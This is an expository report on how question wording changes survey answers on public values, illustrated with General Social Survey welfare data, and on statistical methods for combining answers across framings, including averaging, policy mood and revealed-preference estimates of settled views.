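# Asking the public the same value question under several framings, and combining the answers

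## Why does one question get several answers, and what could be done about it?

A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently depending on how it is put. Survey researchers have reported such effects since at least 1950, and psychologists later found them in judgments about medical treatments, consumer goods and moral problems. They make it harder to learn what the public values, because the result of a poll or vote that uses a single wording may reflect that wording as much as the public's values. One remedy is to ask the question in several ways and combine the answers. This leaves open how to combine them and whether any combination should count as what the public wants.

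The political scientist Larry Bartels describes several American cases in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (2003). The widest gap between wordings comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since 1973 whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems and programmes. In 1984, 1985 and 1986, the survey asked some randomly chosen respondents about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". Only 20 to 25 percent said the country was spending too little on welfare, while 63 to 65 percent said so about assistance to the poor.

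The gap has since grown. Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, give both series for every survey from 1984 on, and the difference never drops below 38 points. These are the percentages saying "too little" in selected years:

| Year | "Welfare" | "Assistance to the poor" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.4 | 63.2 | 38.8 |
| 1994 | 13.1 | 59.3 | 46.2 |
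| 2004 | 23.6 | 69.9 | 46.3 |
| 2014 | 19.8 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 2018 | 23.6 | 73.2 | 49.6 |

The two series tend to move together. Both fell in the mid-1990s and rose between 2014 and 2018, so either wording would show which way opinion was moving. But they differ in level, and therefore on whether a majority wants more spending. In 1984 interviewers also tried "caring for the poor", and 328 of the 473 people who gave an opinion, or 69 percent, said "too little", according to the counts in the survey's codebook entry, *natfarez*. Many polls use only one wording. PBS reported that in a January 2025 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, roughly six in ten adults said too little goes to "assistance to the poor", but readers can't tell from that figure how people would have answered about "welfare".

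Bartels's second case changes the wording less. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported three experiments from the mid-1970s on whether a communist should be free to give a speech. Between 44 and 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" it, but only about half as many would "forbid" it.

The problem also arises in real votes. In 1997 Houston held a referendum on its affirmative action programmes, which aim to give women and minorities more access to city jobs and contracts. The original question was whether to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment". Californians had said yes to a similar question a year earlier, and polls showed that Houston would too. The city council instead asked whether Houston should stop using affirmative action in hiring and contracting. Either version would have changed the law in the same way. Voters said no, by 55 percent to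 45. Polls are the only evidence of how they would have voted under the first wording, but opponents of affirmative action took the change seriously enough to challenge it in court.

### When do two wordings ask the same question?

A frame is a way of asking a question. It includes the wording, the emphasis, the order of the questions and any option presented as the default. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, sorted a rather muddled literature into two kinds of framing.

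Equivalency frames describe the same options, with the same consequences, in different words, such as "5 percent unemployment" and "95 percent employment". The standard demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option, although its consequences were the same.

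Different emphasis frames bring different relevant considerations to mind. A consideration is any reason or association that inclines a person towards one answer. In Druckman's example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether the question presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

The distinction matters because only equivalency frames clearly hold the question fixed. Someone who would permit the rally after thinking about free speech, but stop it after thinking about public safety, may have a good reason for each answer and be responding to whichever one is in view. A pollster who finds a gap between emphasis frames has therefore learned something about what people care about. Someone who would "not allow" a speech but would not "forbid" it has been given no new reason to change their answer. This gap looks much more like an error, though it is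 hard to say which answer is wrong.

Some pairs of wordings are hard to classify. Druckman counts a wording effect as an equivalency effect only where the wordings can clearly be shown to be logically equivalent. Bartels thinks "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" pass this test because both denote the same programmes, and he dismisses attempts to find a difference of substance between them. That seems too quick, because Smith and Son remark that people like the idea of government help for those on low incomes, while many regard welfare as a failed programme, and a respondent could hold both views without contradiction. Other pairs in the same survey are plainly not equivalent. In 2018, 54.7 percent said the country spends too little on "solving the problems of the big cities", but only 21.7 percent said so of "assistance to big cities". Smith and Son attribute the difference to the promise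 of results in the first phrase, and a city can receive assistance without solving its problems. The Houston wordings belong to both kinds, because their legal consequences were identical but one brought to mind a principle of equal treatment and the other the programmes themselves.

Even strictly equivalent wordings may convey different information. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman describe this "information leakage" account of framing, which they trace to Sher and McKenzie. Commentators tend to mention a baseball team's wins when it is doing well and its losses when it is doing badly, so a listener who hears about losses can reasonably infer that the team is below par, whatever the number is. On this account, people who respond to the frame are using evidence about the speaker. Sahn and colleagues point out that the responses are still inconsistent,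 since the baselines suggested by the two frames cannot both be true. But the account does weaken the case for calling these people silly.

### How far do answers move?

The cases above are famous because their effects are large. To estimate the usual size of framing effects in politics, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments with 64,083 participants. They found a medium-sized effect on attitudes, d = 0.41, where d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would turn an even split into roughly 66 to 34. Effects were smaller in more realistic studies where people encountered competing frames, and effects on behaviour were negligible.

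That last result is somewhat reassuring for people who study political campaigns, but less so for pollsters, because the stated answer is all they have to report.

The more recent *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) covers moral judgments, which are closer to the value questions in this report. It pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared descriptions of the same outcomes in positive terms (lives saved) and negative terms (lives lost), and found a moderate effect. A broad review of linguistic framing by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) also concludes that framing is powerful but that its effects are "not inevitable".

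Sahn and colleagues cite a count by Brugman and Burgers of 372 political framing experiments published since 2000, only 10 percent of which used equivalency frames, such as "forbid" and "not allow". If Amsalem and Zoizner's pool of studies has a similar mix, their average of 0.41 mostly measures what happens when people hear different considerations, and is weak evidence about the effect of equivalency frames.

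Sahn and colleagues surveyed 3,510 American adults in January 2020. Some respondents read that 80 percent of Americans live close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care, others that 20 percent live too far away. Similar pairs covered school completion, drinking water and debris in fish. On seven-point scales, the negative versions raised average anger from 3.06 to 3.73 (36 percent of a standard deviation) and the priority people wanted government to give the problem from 4.29 to 4.57 (16 percent). Other respondents read about a policy described either as raising the good figure from 80 to 90 percent or as cutting the bad one from 20 to 10. The framing had no detectable effect on support for the policy on any of the four issues. So this kind of rewording can change how people feel about a problem without changing their support for a remedy.

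Even the welfare effect, though widespread, varies in strength between groups. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) analyses 20,783 answers from 1986 to 2010 and finds the effect statistically significant in subgroups as small as a fifth of the sample. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) summarises work by Green and Kern (2012), who found the effect stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. The choice of word therefore changes the apparent gap between the parties as well as the overall level of support.

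However, YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) found no significant difference when it asked half of a sample of 1,110 American citizens about "welfare" and the other half about "assistance". The stated margin of error was 3.5 points for the whole sample, which makes it about 7 points for a comparison of the halves, so a gap of 40 or 50 points would have been visible. The questions differed from the General Social Survey's in two ways. They asked about the amount going to particular groups, such as students, refugees or homeless people, and they did not add "to the poor" after "assistance". Naming the recipients may have made the label matter less, or the phrase "the poor" may always have contributed more to the effect than the word "welfare". The survey cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that even a well-known framing effect should be tested on a new question before anyone assumes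 it applies there.

Nearly all of these experiments use a split-ballot design, in which each respondent sees only one randomly assigned frame. Randomisation makes the groups comparable, so a large difference between them must come from the frame. But the design doesn't show how any one person would have answered the other version. If a share *a* of respondents chooses some answer under frame 1 and a share *b* chooses it under frame 2, then at least |*a* − *b*| of the public would change their answer with the frame. The true share could be much higher, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. In the 2018 welfare figures, sampling error aside, the share who would say "too little" to one wording and not to the other is between 50 and 97 percent.

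A within-person design, in which each respondent answers under several frames, would settle the matter directly. But people may notice the repetition and make their answers consistent, which is one reason experiments that show people both frames need separate treatment.

### Do people have an opinion for the question to find?

Bartels argues that citizens have attitudes but not preferences. An attitude is a real leaning for or against something that comes to mind, such as distaste for welfare or sympathy for the poor. A preference, in the sense that democratic theory needs, is a definite ranking of the options, which any reasonable wording would bring out. People have many attitudes, and different questions tap different ones. If he is right, there is no true preference behind the two welfare results that a better pollster could uncover. He asks whether the "forbid" or the "not allow" result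 reflects the public's true opinion, and answers that he can suggest no sensible way to tell.

He thinks the problem persists even on subjects that people know and care about. In a 1997 election survey that Virginia Sapiro analysed, half the respondents rated "supporters of abortion" and "opponents of abortion" on a 100-point scale of warmth, and the other half rated "pro-choice people" and "pro-life people". Both camps scored much better under the names they had chosen for themselves, among both well-informed and less-informed respondents. He also doubts that a few days of deliberation with experts and moderators would reconcile people's views of "welfare" with their views of "assistance to the poor".

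Druckman interprets the evidence more favorably to citizens. He sets two requirements for a competent citizen: preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of a description, and they should not result from manipulation by elites. Equivalency effects violate the first requirement, but he finds only isolated cases of incompetence in the research and concludes that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. Emphasis frames support his view because they give people substantive considerations. Both authors discuss a 1950 study by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley that illustrates this. When Americans were asked only whether communist reporters should be let into the United States, 36 percent said yes. That rose to 73 percent when interviewers first asked whether Russia should let in American reporters. Druckman attributes the difference to a norm of evenhandedness,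 which is a respectable reason to change one's answer.

Bartels partly agrees. He suspects most observers would find the 73 percent more legitimate, because it reflects a consideration that people themselves regard as relevant once they think of it. But he objects that if one extra consideration improves the answer, others might improve it further, and no interviewer can raise them all, so somebody has to choose which to include. Bartels has the stronger argument on this point. Druckman defends the citizens as reasonable, but even an entirely reasonable public could return 36 percent one day and 73 percent the next, and whoever commissioned the poll still wouldn't know which number to act on.

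Bartels overreaches in moving from "the total changes" to "citizens have no preferences". In the forbid/allow experiments the totals differ by roughly 22 to 26 points, so about three-quarters of the public could be giving the same answer either way, though split-ballot results cannot prove that they are. Some people may have a settled view on an issue while others do not, and a method for combining answers needs a way to handle both groups.

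### Three ways to combine the answers

Bartels wants democratic theorists to give a principled reason for preferring one frame to another when a public decision depends on the answer. The three proposals below are different attempts to avoid relying on a pollster to pick the winning frame. Each starts from a frame set, the collection of frames used to ask the question.

A small example makes them easier to compare. A hundred people choose between two options, X and Y, under two frames:

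| Group | Under frame 1 | Under frame 2 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, for X | X | X | 45 |
| Consistent, for Y | Y | Y | 35 |
| Switchers | X | Y | 20 |
| **Total support for X** | **65** | **45** | **100** |

Consistent respondents give the same answer under every frame in the set, while switchers' answers depend on the frame. This example assumes that all 20 switchers switch in the same direction. A split-ballot poll would show only the totals in the bottom row, 65 and 45, which are consistent with any number of switchers from 20 to 90.

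One proposal is to accept an answer only if it has a frame-invariant majority, meaning that a majority chooses it under every frame in the set. There may be no such answer, so the proposal needs a default option for that case.

Another way to combine the answers is to take the cross-frame average, which is the mean of an answer's support over all the frames, weighted if some frames should count more than others. This always yields a number, but what the number measures depends partly on how people arrive at survey answers, and in particular on whether they sample from a stock of considerations.

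The remaining proposal lets respondents choose the frame. Each person sees all the frames and then makes a frame endorsement, a judgment about which one should govern their own answer. The pollster might ask, "Now that you have seen every version, which do you want us to go by?" The choice makes no difference to the answers of the 80 consistent respondents in the table, provided that seeing the frames together does not change their minds. It does determine the answers of the 20 switchers, and the table does not show how they would choose. A pollster can compute the other two measures from a split-ballot survey, but this one requires showing every frame to the same people.

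## What does an average across framings measure?

If everyone has an opinion and each wording distorts it a little, averaging over several wordings might cancel the distortions and leave the opinion. But if people work out their answers on the spot, the average is harder to interpret, because there may be no fully formed opinion to recover. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about which description is right. Much of the argument is about a more basic problem than framing, which is that people often contradict themselves when asked exactly the same question in a later interview.

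### Answers made from whatever comes to mind

In January and June 1980, the National Election Studies, an academic survey of American voters, asked the same people the same questions. On relations with Russia and the level of government services, only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no real view on such issues and pick an option almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have stable "true attitudes", but that vaguely worded questions measure them with error. Zaller and Feldman rejected both explanations in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992).

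On their account, most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance, though people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently, including anything the questionnaire has just mentioned. They then average whatever has come to mind and choose the option the average favors. They may have many considerations to average if they have thought hard about the issue, or only one if they are hurrying through a telephone interview.

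On this account, a frame such as "welfare" makes people more likely to think of some of these considerations, but it does not have to introduce them.

The main evidence comes from telephone interviews with 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. Interviewers asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should make special efforts to help black Americans, and whether it should provide more or fewer services. A random half of the respondents answered each question first and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half had to "stop and think" about each question by discussing its main phrases before answering. Coders then recorded which side each remark favoured.

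Over the two interviews, 36 to 48 percent of the first group showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue, as did about three-quarters of the stop-and-think group. This measure is loose, since it counts even a remark like "that's a tough question." But a stricter one, which requires at least one remark on each side, still counts 63 to 71 percent of the stop-and-think group as ambivalent. Much of the conflict shows up only between interviews. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman 1987), the first report on the data, found that about 40 percent of this group made opposing remarks within a single interview, compared with about two-thirds over both. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

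People with mixed considerations also changed their answers more often. Among those who explained their answers afterwards, 87 to 96 percent of people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both interviews. The figure was 50 to 59 percent for people whose remarks were evenly divided, which is close to chance, but there were only 7 to 11 such people on each issue.

The evidence has weaknesses. Coders disagreed on 10 to 15 percent of cases. Remarks matched answers much better when people made them afterwards (average correlation about 0.70) than beforehand (about 0.40). Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this difference to coding error, but the same pattern would appear if people were simply justifying what they had just said. Also, if answers are small samples of a larger stock of considerations, making people search their memories first should make their answers more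 stable, but it didn't. Zaller and Feldman suspect a flaw in the design, because the two groups had different opportunities to decline to answer. They also mention experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people who had to give reasons for their attitudes reported those attitudes less reliably. So showing people more considerations may not move them closer to the balance of everything they believe.

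### Is there a stored opinion underneath?

Psychologists developed a similar theory at about the same time. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages, in which people interpret the question, retrieve some relevant beliefs, combine these into a judgment (for example by averaging them) and fit the judgment to the available options. The retrieved beliefs are a sample that overrepresents the most accessible ones. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *The psychology of survey response*, develop this into the belief-sampling model. It differs from Zaller and Feldman's model mainly in what it counts as an attitude. For Tourangeau and Rasinski, an attitude is the whole network of beliefs, images and feelings in long-term memory, which can be stable even when the answers are not. Zaller and Feldman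 think most people have no true attitude on most issues.

The four stages matter for averaging because a frame can affect any of them. Some experiments suggest that frames affect retrieval. In *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, which covered abortion, welfare spending, aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and the "Star Wars" missile defence plan, changing the preceding questions changed the answers on three of the four issues. Zaller and Feldman cite related work in which changing the earlier questions shifted the answers of people with mixed feelings about an issue they thought important by an average of 19 percentage points, but did not shift other people's answers at all. We would expect this if people answer by sampling from their considerations, because someone whose considerations all support the same answer will give that answer whichever of them comes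 to mind.

Other frames change what people think the question is. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5 percent favoured it. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5 percent did, apparently because they took it for an anti-inflation measure. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue and clearer wording, the effect disappeared. The average for the bill is 20 percent, but it is hard to say what 20 percent of people supported, because the two groups seem to have had different bills in mind. Averaging makes sense only when the frames ask about the same thing. Zaller and Feldman suspect that differences in interpretation caused more of the instability in their data than differences in retrieval did, which would make averaging harder to justify.

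The rival view is that people store attitudes and report them with error. *Static stability and evolving constraint* supports it with American panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, which show surprisingly stable preferences in many policy areas after a statistical correction for measurement error. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found that people look much more consistent when researchers average their answers to many questions on the same broad subject. Sampling could also explain this, because an average over many small samples is steadier than any one of them. In *The Construction of Attitudes*, Schwarz and Bohner (2001) favour the view that people construct their judgments when asked, but they concede that a conclusive test is surprisingly hard to design and that each theory fits the data with a few plausible assumptions.

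What an average across framings measures may well differ between issues. In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan analysed the answers of 1,137 Americans to 13 policy questions in January 2014, 513 of whom answered again in late February. On average, 45 percent of the variation was instability, 42 percent came from stable views that a person's other opinions did not predict, and 14 percent came from a general left-right outlook. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable, while those on trade unions were very unstable. "Instability" includes measurement error and sampling from memory, which the data cannot separate.

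A pollster can average across framings without settling the dispute over whether people store attitudes or sample considerations, because in both cases what the average recovers depends on which frames the pollster used. If people store attitudes, the average recovers them only if the errors that the frames introduce cancel out. If people sample considerations, the average recovers the balance of those considerations only if the frames favour the two sides equally.

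### When do the pushes cancel?

Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of a proposal and four against, and answers from the first one that comes to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind first, this person says yes 60 percent of the time, and a public made up of such people splits 60 to 40. In 1987, Zaller and Feldman thought their evidence, though inconclusive, fitted people answering from a single dominant consideration better than people adding up many.

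Suppose a frame doubles the weight of the cons, so that each is twice as likely to come to mind as each pro. The cons then have a total weight of 8 and the pros 6, so 6/14 of the public, or 43 percent, says yes. A frame that doubles the weight of the pros instead gives 12/16, or 75 percent. The average of the two results is 59 percent, one point below the unframed result of 60 percent.

But if the pollster uses two con frames and one pro frame, the average is 54 percent. With four con frames and one pro frame, it falls to 49 percent, no longer a majority, although nobody's considerations have changed. The average therefore estimates support under the mix of frames the pollster chose. It approaches the unframed figure only if the frames' effects cancel out.

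Even the average of a balanced pair is not exactly 60, because frames of equal strength move the percentage by unequal amounts. Their effects do cancel exactly in the odds, the ratio of yes answers to no answers. The unframed odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5. The pro frame doubles them to 3, the con frame halves them to 0.75, and the geometric mean of 3 and 0.75 is 1.5. Averaging the odds this way is exact here only because everybody has the same ten considerations. In a more varied public, it would also be approximate.

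The result also depends on how much people think. If they draw three considerations at random, with repeats allowed, and go with the majority, 65 percent say yes without a frame, 39 percent under the con frame and 84 percent under the pro frame. The average across the two frames is 62 percent, so the gap has grown from one point to three. For people who recall all ten considerations, the result depends on how the frame works. If it only affects which considerations come to mind, it has no effect on these people, and they all say yes every time. But if it also changes how much each consideration matters to them, the cons outweigh the pros by 8 to 6 under the con frame and everyone says no. The average is then 50 percent, compared with 100 percent without a frame. A real public would swing less, because people's considerations differ, but using balanced frames still doesn't guarantee a balanced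 result.

A pollster also cannot easily tell whether the frames are balanced. Schwarz and Bohner describe an experiment involving Colin Powell, a widely admired American general. People rated the Republican Party more highly if they had first been asked which party Powell had recently joined, apparently because they thought of him as part of it. They rated it lower if they had been asked which party had offered to run him for president, an offer he declined, apparently because they compared the party with him. Counting the frames that sound favourable and unfavourable is therefore a poor way to check for balance. Measuring the effects helps only partly, because a split-ballot survey measures the difference between two frames but not how far either is from neutral.

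The unframed 60 percent is also an idealisation, because it assumes that every consideration is equally likely to come to mind. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that people tend to recall the considerations that are most accessible, which may not be the most important. If someone has six minor reasons for a proposal and four weighty ones against it, even a perfect estimate of the 60 percent would be a poor guide to what they would want on reflection.

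### Why more respondents do not help

Statisticians have a standard way to treat frames as a source of error. They write the answer that person *i* gives under frame *f* as

*Y*(*i*, *f*) = μ + *P*(*i*) + *F*(*f*) + *PF*(*i*, *f*) + *e*(*i*, *f*)

Here μ is the overall mean, *P* is how far this person's answers usually fall above or below it, and *F* is how far this frame moves the average answer. *PF* accounts for a frame affecting some people more than others, as "welfare" seems to affect Republicans more than Democrats, and *e* is noise. This is a random-effects model, meaning it treats both the people and the frames as random draws from larger populations.

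To separate *PF* from *e*, a researcher has to ask the same person under the same frame more than once. Lauderdale and colleagues could not distinguish stable personal views from instability when they used only the January answers. The noise may be considerable. Someone who has six pros and four cons in mind, and answers from one picked at random, will give different answers 48 percent of the time when asked the identical question twice, so a changed answer does not prove that the frame changed it.

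Suppose now that a pollster divides *n* respondents equally among *k* frames. The variance of the average result is

σ_F² / *k* + σ_R² / *n*

where σ_F is the standard deviation between frames and σ_R is the standard deviation of answers among people who see the same frame. Extra respondents shrink only the second part. If the standard deviation between frames is 10 percentage points, then four frames leave a standard error of 10/√4, or 5 points, however large the sample. The table gives the total standard error in percentage points when support is near 50 percent, so that σ_R is about 50 points:

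| Number of frames | 1,000 respondents | 100,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

A pollster who has interviewed 1,000 people using four frames would gain almost nothing from another 99,000 interviews, but could nearly halve the error by writing twelve more frames for the original 1,000 people. The usual margin of error for a poll of that size, about 3 points, leaves out frame error. The 5-point figure for four frames is optimistic because it assumes that the pollster already knows the spread between frames. If the four results are the only evidence of that spread, a 95 percent interval extends about 16 points on either side of the average.

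All of this assumes that the pollster drew the frames independently and at random from a defined population, such as every wording that national newspapers used for the issue in the past year. Without a defined population, the mean μ and the spread σ_F are undefined. A large sample of respondents will precisely measure the average across four wordings that a pollster made up, but that average is not a reliable guide to how people would answer a fifth. This doesn't matter when, for example, the law allows only two versions of a ballot question, because those two are the whole population and there is no frame error to estimate.

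The General Social Survey's results for 1984 show that the choice of wordings can determine whether the average is a majority for more spending. The 24 percent for "welfare" and the 63 percent for "assistance to the poor" average to 44 percent. Including the 69 percent for "caring for the poor" raises the average to 52 percent. The third wording is arguably a near-copy of the second and might deserve less weight, but an unweighted average counts all three equally.

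The random-effects model can also make an average seem more neutral than it is. It defines μ as the mean over the population of frames, so the frame effects average to zero by definition. If most of the newspapers' wordings favor the same side, μ is shifted toward that side, and adding frames makes the estimate more precise but not more neutral.

### What policy mood can and cannot do

The best-known attempt to combine many differently worded questions is political scientist James Stimson's index of "policy mood", a running estimate of how liberal or conservative Americans are about what government should do. The index combines questions on different policies, so it is only loosely comparable to asking one question under several framings, but the same problem of wording arises.

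Stimson (2017), in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*, explains the algorithm using 154 survey questions from 1952 to 2016. Asking every question every year would have produced 10,010 results, but there are only 3,308 because pollsters ask about whatever is topical. A simple yearly average would therefore jump about as the mix of questions changed. Stimson also could not correct for the wordings directly because, as he puts it, "there is no science of question wording", and nobody knows how much support a given question ought to attract.

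Stimson compares each question only with itself. He scores a question in a given year by the liberal answers as a share of all liberal and conservative answers, then divides that score by the same question's score in another year. If a wording always multiplies liberal support by some factor *c*, and underlying support is *m*₁ in the first year and *m*₂ in the second, the ratio is *cm*₂/*cm*₁, or *m*₂/*m*₁, so the wording doesn't affect it. Stimson averages these ratios across questions, giving more weight to questions that follow the common trend, and links them into a series by working both backwards from the last year and forwards from the first.

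Stimson gives an example in Mother Jones' *James Stimson Answers My Questions About the Stimson Mood Index* (2019). When Gallup asks people whether their federal income taxes are too high, too low or about right, very few say "too low", which taken at face value would make the public look firmly conservative on tax. The question still helps to measure change, because the share who say "about right" rises and falls with other signs of liberalism.

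We can roughly check whether a wording changes answers by a constant factor by comparing the percentages who said "too little" in the two welfare series. Between 2014 and 2018, that share rose by 19 percent of its starting level for "welfare" and by 15 percent for "assistance to the poor", which is close agreement given how far apart the levels are. But between 1984 and 1994 it fell by 46 percent for "welfare" and by only 6 percent for "assistance to the poor", so the effect of the word "welfare" had changed. Such changes may average out over many questions, but this isn't guaranteed.

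Stimson's own tests suggest that his method tracks trends well. With five artificial questions, his estimates correlated with the true series at 0.983 or better, although he gave those questions only sampling error and no variation specific to each question. A separate measure by Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw, which uses a different model and partly different questions, correlates with his at 0.78. The current series, on Stimson's *Data* page, runs to 2024. Good Authority, a politics site, notes that the series is most conservative in 1952 and 1980, when the Republicans Dwight Eisenhower and Ronald Reagan won the presidency by landslides.

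The level of a mood score still depends on which questions are in the collection. A score of 60 means that the typical question, after weighting, draws 60 percent liberal answers. A collection with more questions about "welfare" and fewer about "the poor" could give a lower score for the same public. Policy mood can therefore show that Americans became more liberal between two dates, but not whether a majority wants a particular policy, which is what a poll or vote on a value question usually has to establish.

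### What the average leaves out

In the hundred-person table, the unweighted average of 65 and 45 is 55, so X wins. The 45 consistent supporters of X count in full, and each of the 20 switchers counts as half a supporter. But the average would be the same in the extreme case where 90 people switched, 55 from X to Y and 35 from Y to X. Only 10 people would then have supported X under both frames, and nobody would have supported Y under both.

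Zaller and Feldman read a poll as "a balance of considerations" rather than a count of people with settled views. On their reading, if 55 percent approve of the president, the public is favourable on balance, even though a different 55 percent might approve next month. That is a reasonable way to interpret an approval rating, but it is a less satisfying basis for a binding decision, because people who lose a vote may fairly ask how many of their fellow citizens actually wanted the result.

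A senior scientist at the polling company Gallup argues against searching for one correct number. In Gallup's *The Scientific Approach to Question Wording Differences*, he says that variation between wordings makes polls more valuable because it shows what people are responding to. His example is the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. A Fox News poll found general support for it, while a CBS News poll found considerable worry about losing civil liberties to anti-terrorism measures. He concludes that the public wanted the government to fight terrorism at home but also feared that it would go too far. An average of the two polls would not have shown that the public held both views.

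This is good advice for anyone trying to understand the public, and a pollster can easily follow it by publishing the result for each frame beside the average. But an official would still have to decide which number to act on. Separate results also don't always reveal ambivalence. If 45 of 100 people moved from X to Y between two frames, another 45 moved from Y to X, and 10 chose X both times, each frame would show 55 percent for X. The wording would appear to make no difference, even though 90 people had changed their answer.

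## What can be learned from people whose answers do not change?

An average mixes the answers of people with settled views and people who follow the wording. Another approach looks for the settled views first, treating an answer as a person's preference only if that person would give it under every frame. Two pairs of economists independently developed versions of this rule at about the same time.

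Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a choice problem as a set of options, *A*, and a frame, *f*. They define a frame as information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of the candidates on a ballot or an online shop's default option. A person ranks *x* above *y* if they choose *x* over *y* in every frame.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use "ancillary condition" for a feature of the situation that may affect a choice but that a social planner would ignore in judging the result. By their definition, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if they never choose *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions and other options. The two rules can differ when there are three or more options. For a question with two answers, under both rules, a person prefers X only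 if they choose X under every frame.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never runs in a circle, with *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. They also prove that it ranks more pairs of options than any other rule that never overrules a person's own choices. But it gives no ranking for switchers, and adding a frame to the set can turn consistent respondents into switchers but never the reverse. A pollster who includes one confusing wording will therefore count fewer people as having a preference. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but they want the reasons stated openly.

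Both rules need a way to tell a frame from a real difference between the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so colour is part of the option, but the order in which the dealer listed the cars is part of the frame. Emphasis frames count as frames by that test, because a Klan rally is the same event whether the pollster mentions free speech or public safety. Salant and Rubinstein's definition is harder to satisfy because it requires a frame to be irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, and a reminder about free speech is relevant to whether to permit a rally. Equivalency frames fit their definition much better.

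Salant and Rubinstein also warn that what people choose is not necessarily what is good for them. This is a serious worry for economists who want to measure welfare, but a smaller one for pollsters, who only ask what people want.

### Estimating settled views from one answer each

If every respondent answered under every frame, a pollster could simply count the consistent ones, though a person's first answer might influence the second. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the same thing from a split-ballot survey. They need four assumptions:

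1. The frame affects what people choose but not what they want.
2. Which frame a person sees has nothing to do with how they would answer. Random assignment guarantees this.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. If a frame changes people's answers, it moves all of them in the same direction. Goldin and Reck call this frame monotonicity.

In the hundred-person example, 65 percent choose X under frame 1, which favours X, and 45 percent choose X under frame 2, which favours Y. If a frame never moves anyone away from the answer it favours, everyone who chooses X under frame 2 would also choose it under frame 1, so 45 percent of the public consistently prefers X. By the same reasoning, the 35 percent who choose Y under frame 1 consistently prefer Y. So 80 percent are consistent, and 56 percent of those (45/80) prefer X.

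In general, if a share *a* chooses X under the frame that favours it and a share *b* does so under the other frame, then

share of the public that is consistent = *b* + (1 − *a*)

share of consistent respondents who prefer X = *b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*)

Support for X in the whole population must lie between *b* and *a*, here between 45 and 65 percent. It is 45 percent if all the switchers really prefer Y, and 65 percent if they all really prefer X.

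The estimate gets less precise when few people are consistent. The standard-error formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives the 56 percent a margin of error of about 4 points in a poll of 1,000 people split evenly between the two frames. If the two frames instead gave 90 and 10 percent, only a fifth of the public would be consistent, and the margin would grow to about 9 points.

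For the 2018 welfare figures of 23.6 and 73.2 percent, these formulas imply that 50 percent of Americans would give the same answer to both wordings, and that 47 percent of them would say "too little". Support in the whole population could be anywhere from 24 to 73 percent.

In the hundred-person example, the formula gives 56 percent and the plain average gives 55, a negligible difference. The gap widens when consistent respondents lean strongly to one side, because splitting the switchers evenly moves the average towards 50. Goldin and Reck point out that this could decide a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 80 percent of voters are consistent, 70 percent of those support a measure, and the measure needs two-thirds of the vote. It would get 76 percent under the favourable wording and 56 percent under the other. If officials gave each wording to half the voters, the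 measure would get 66 percent and fail.

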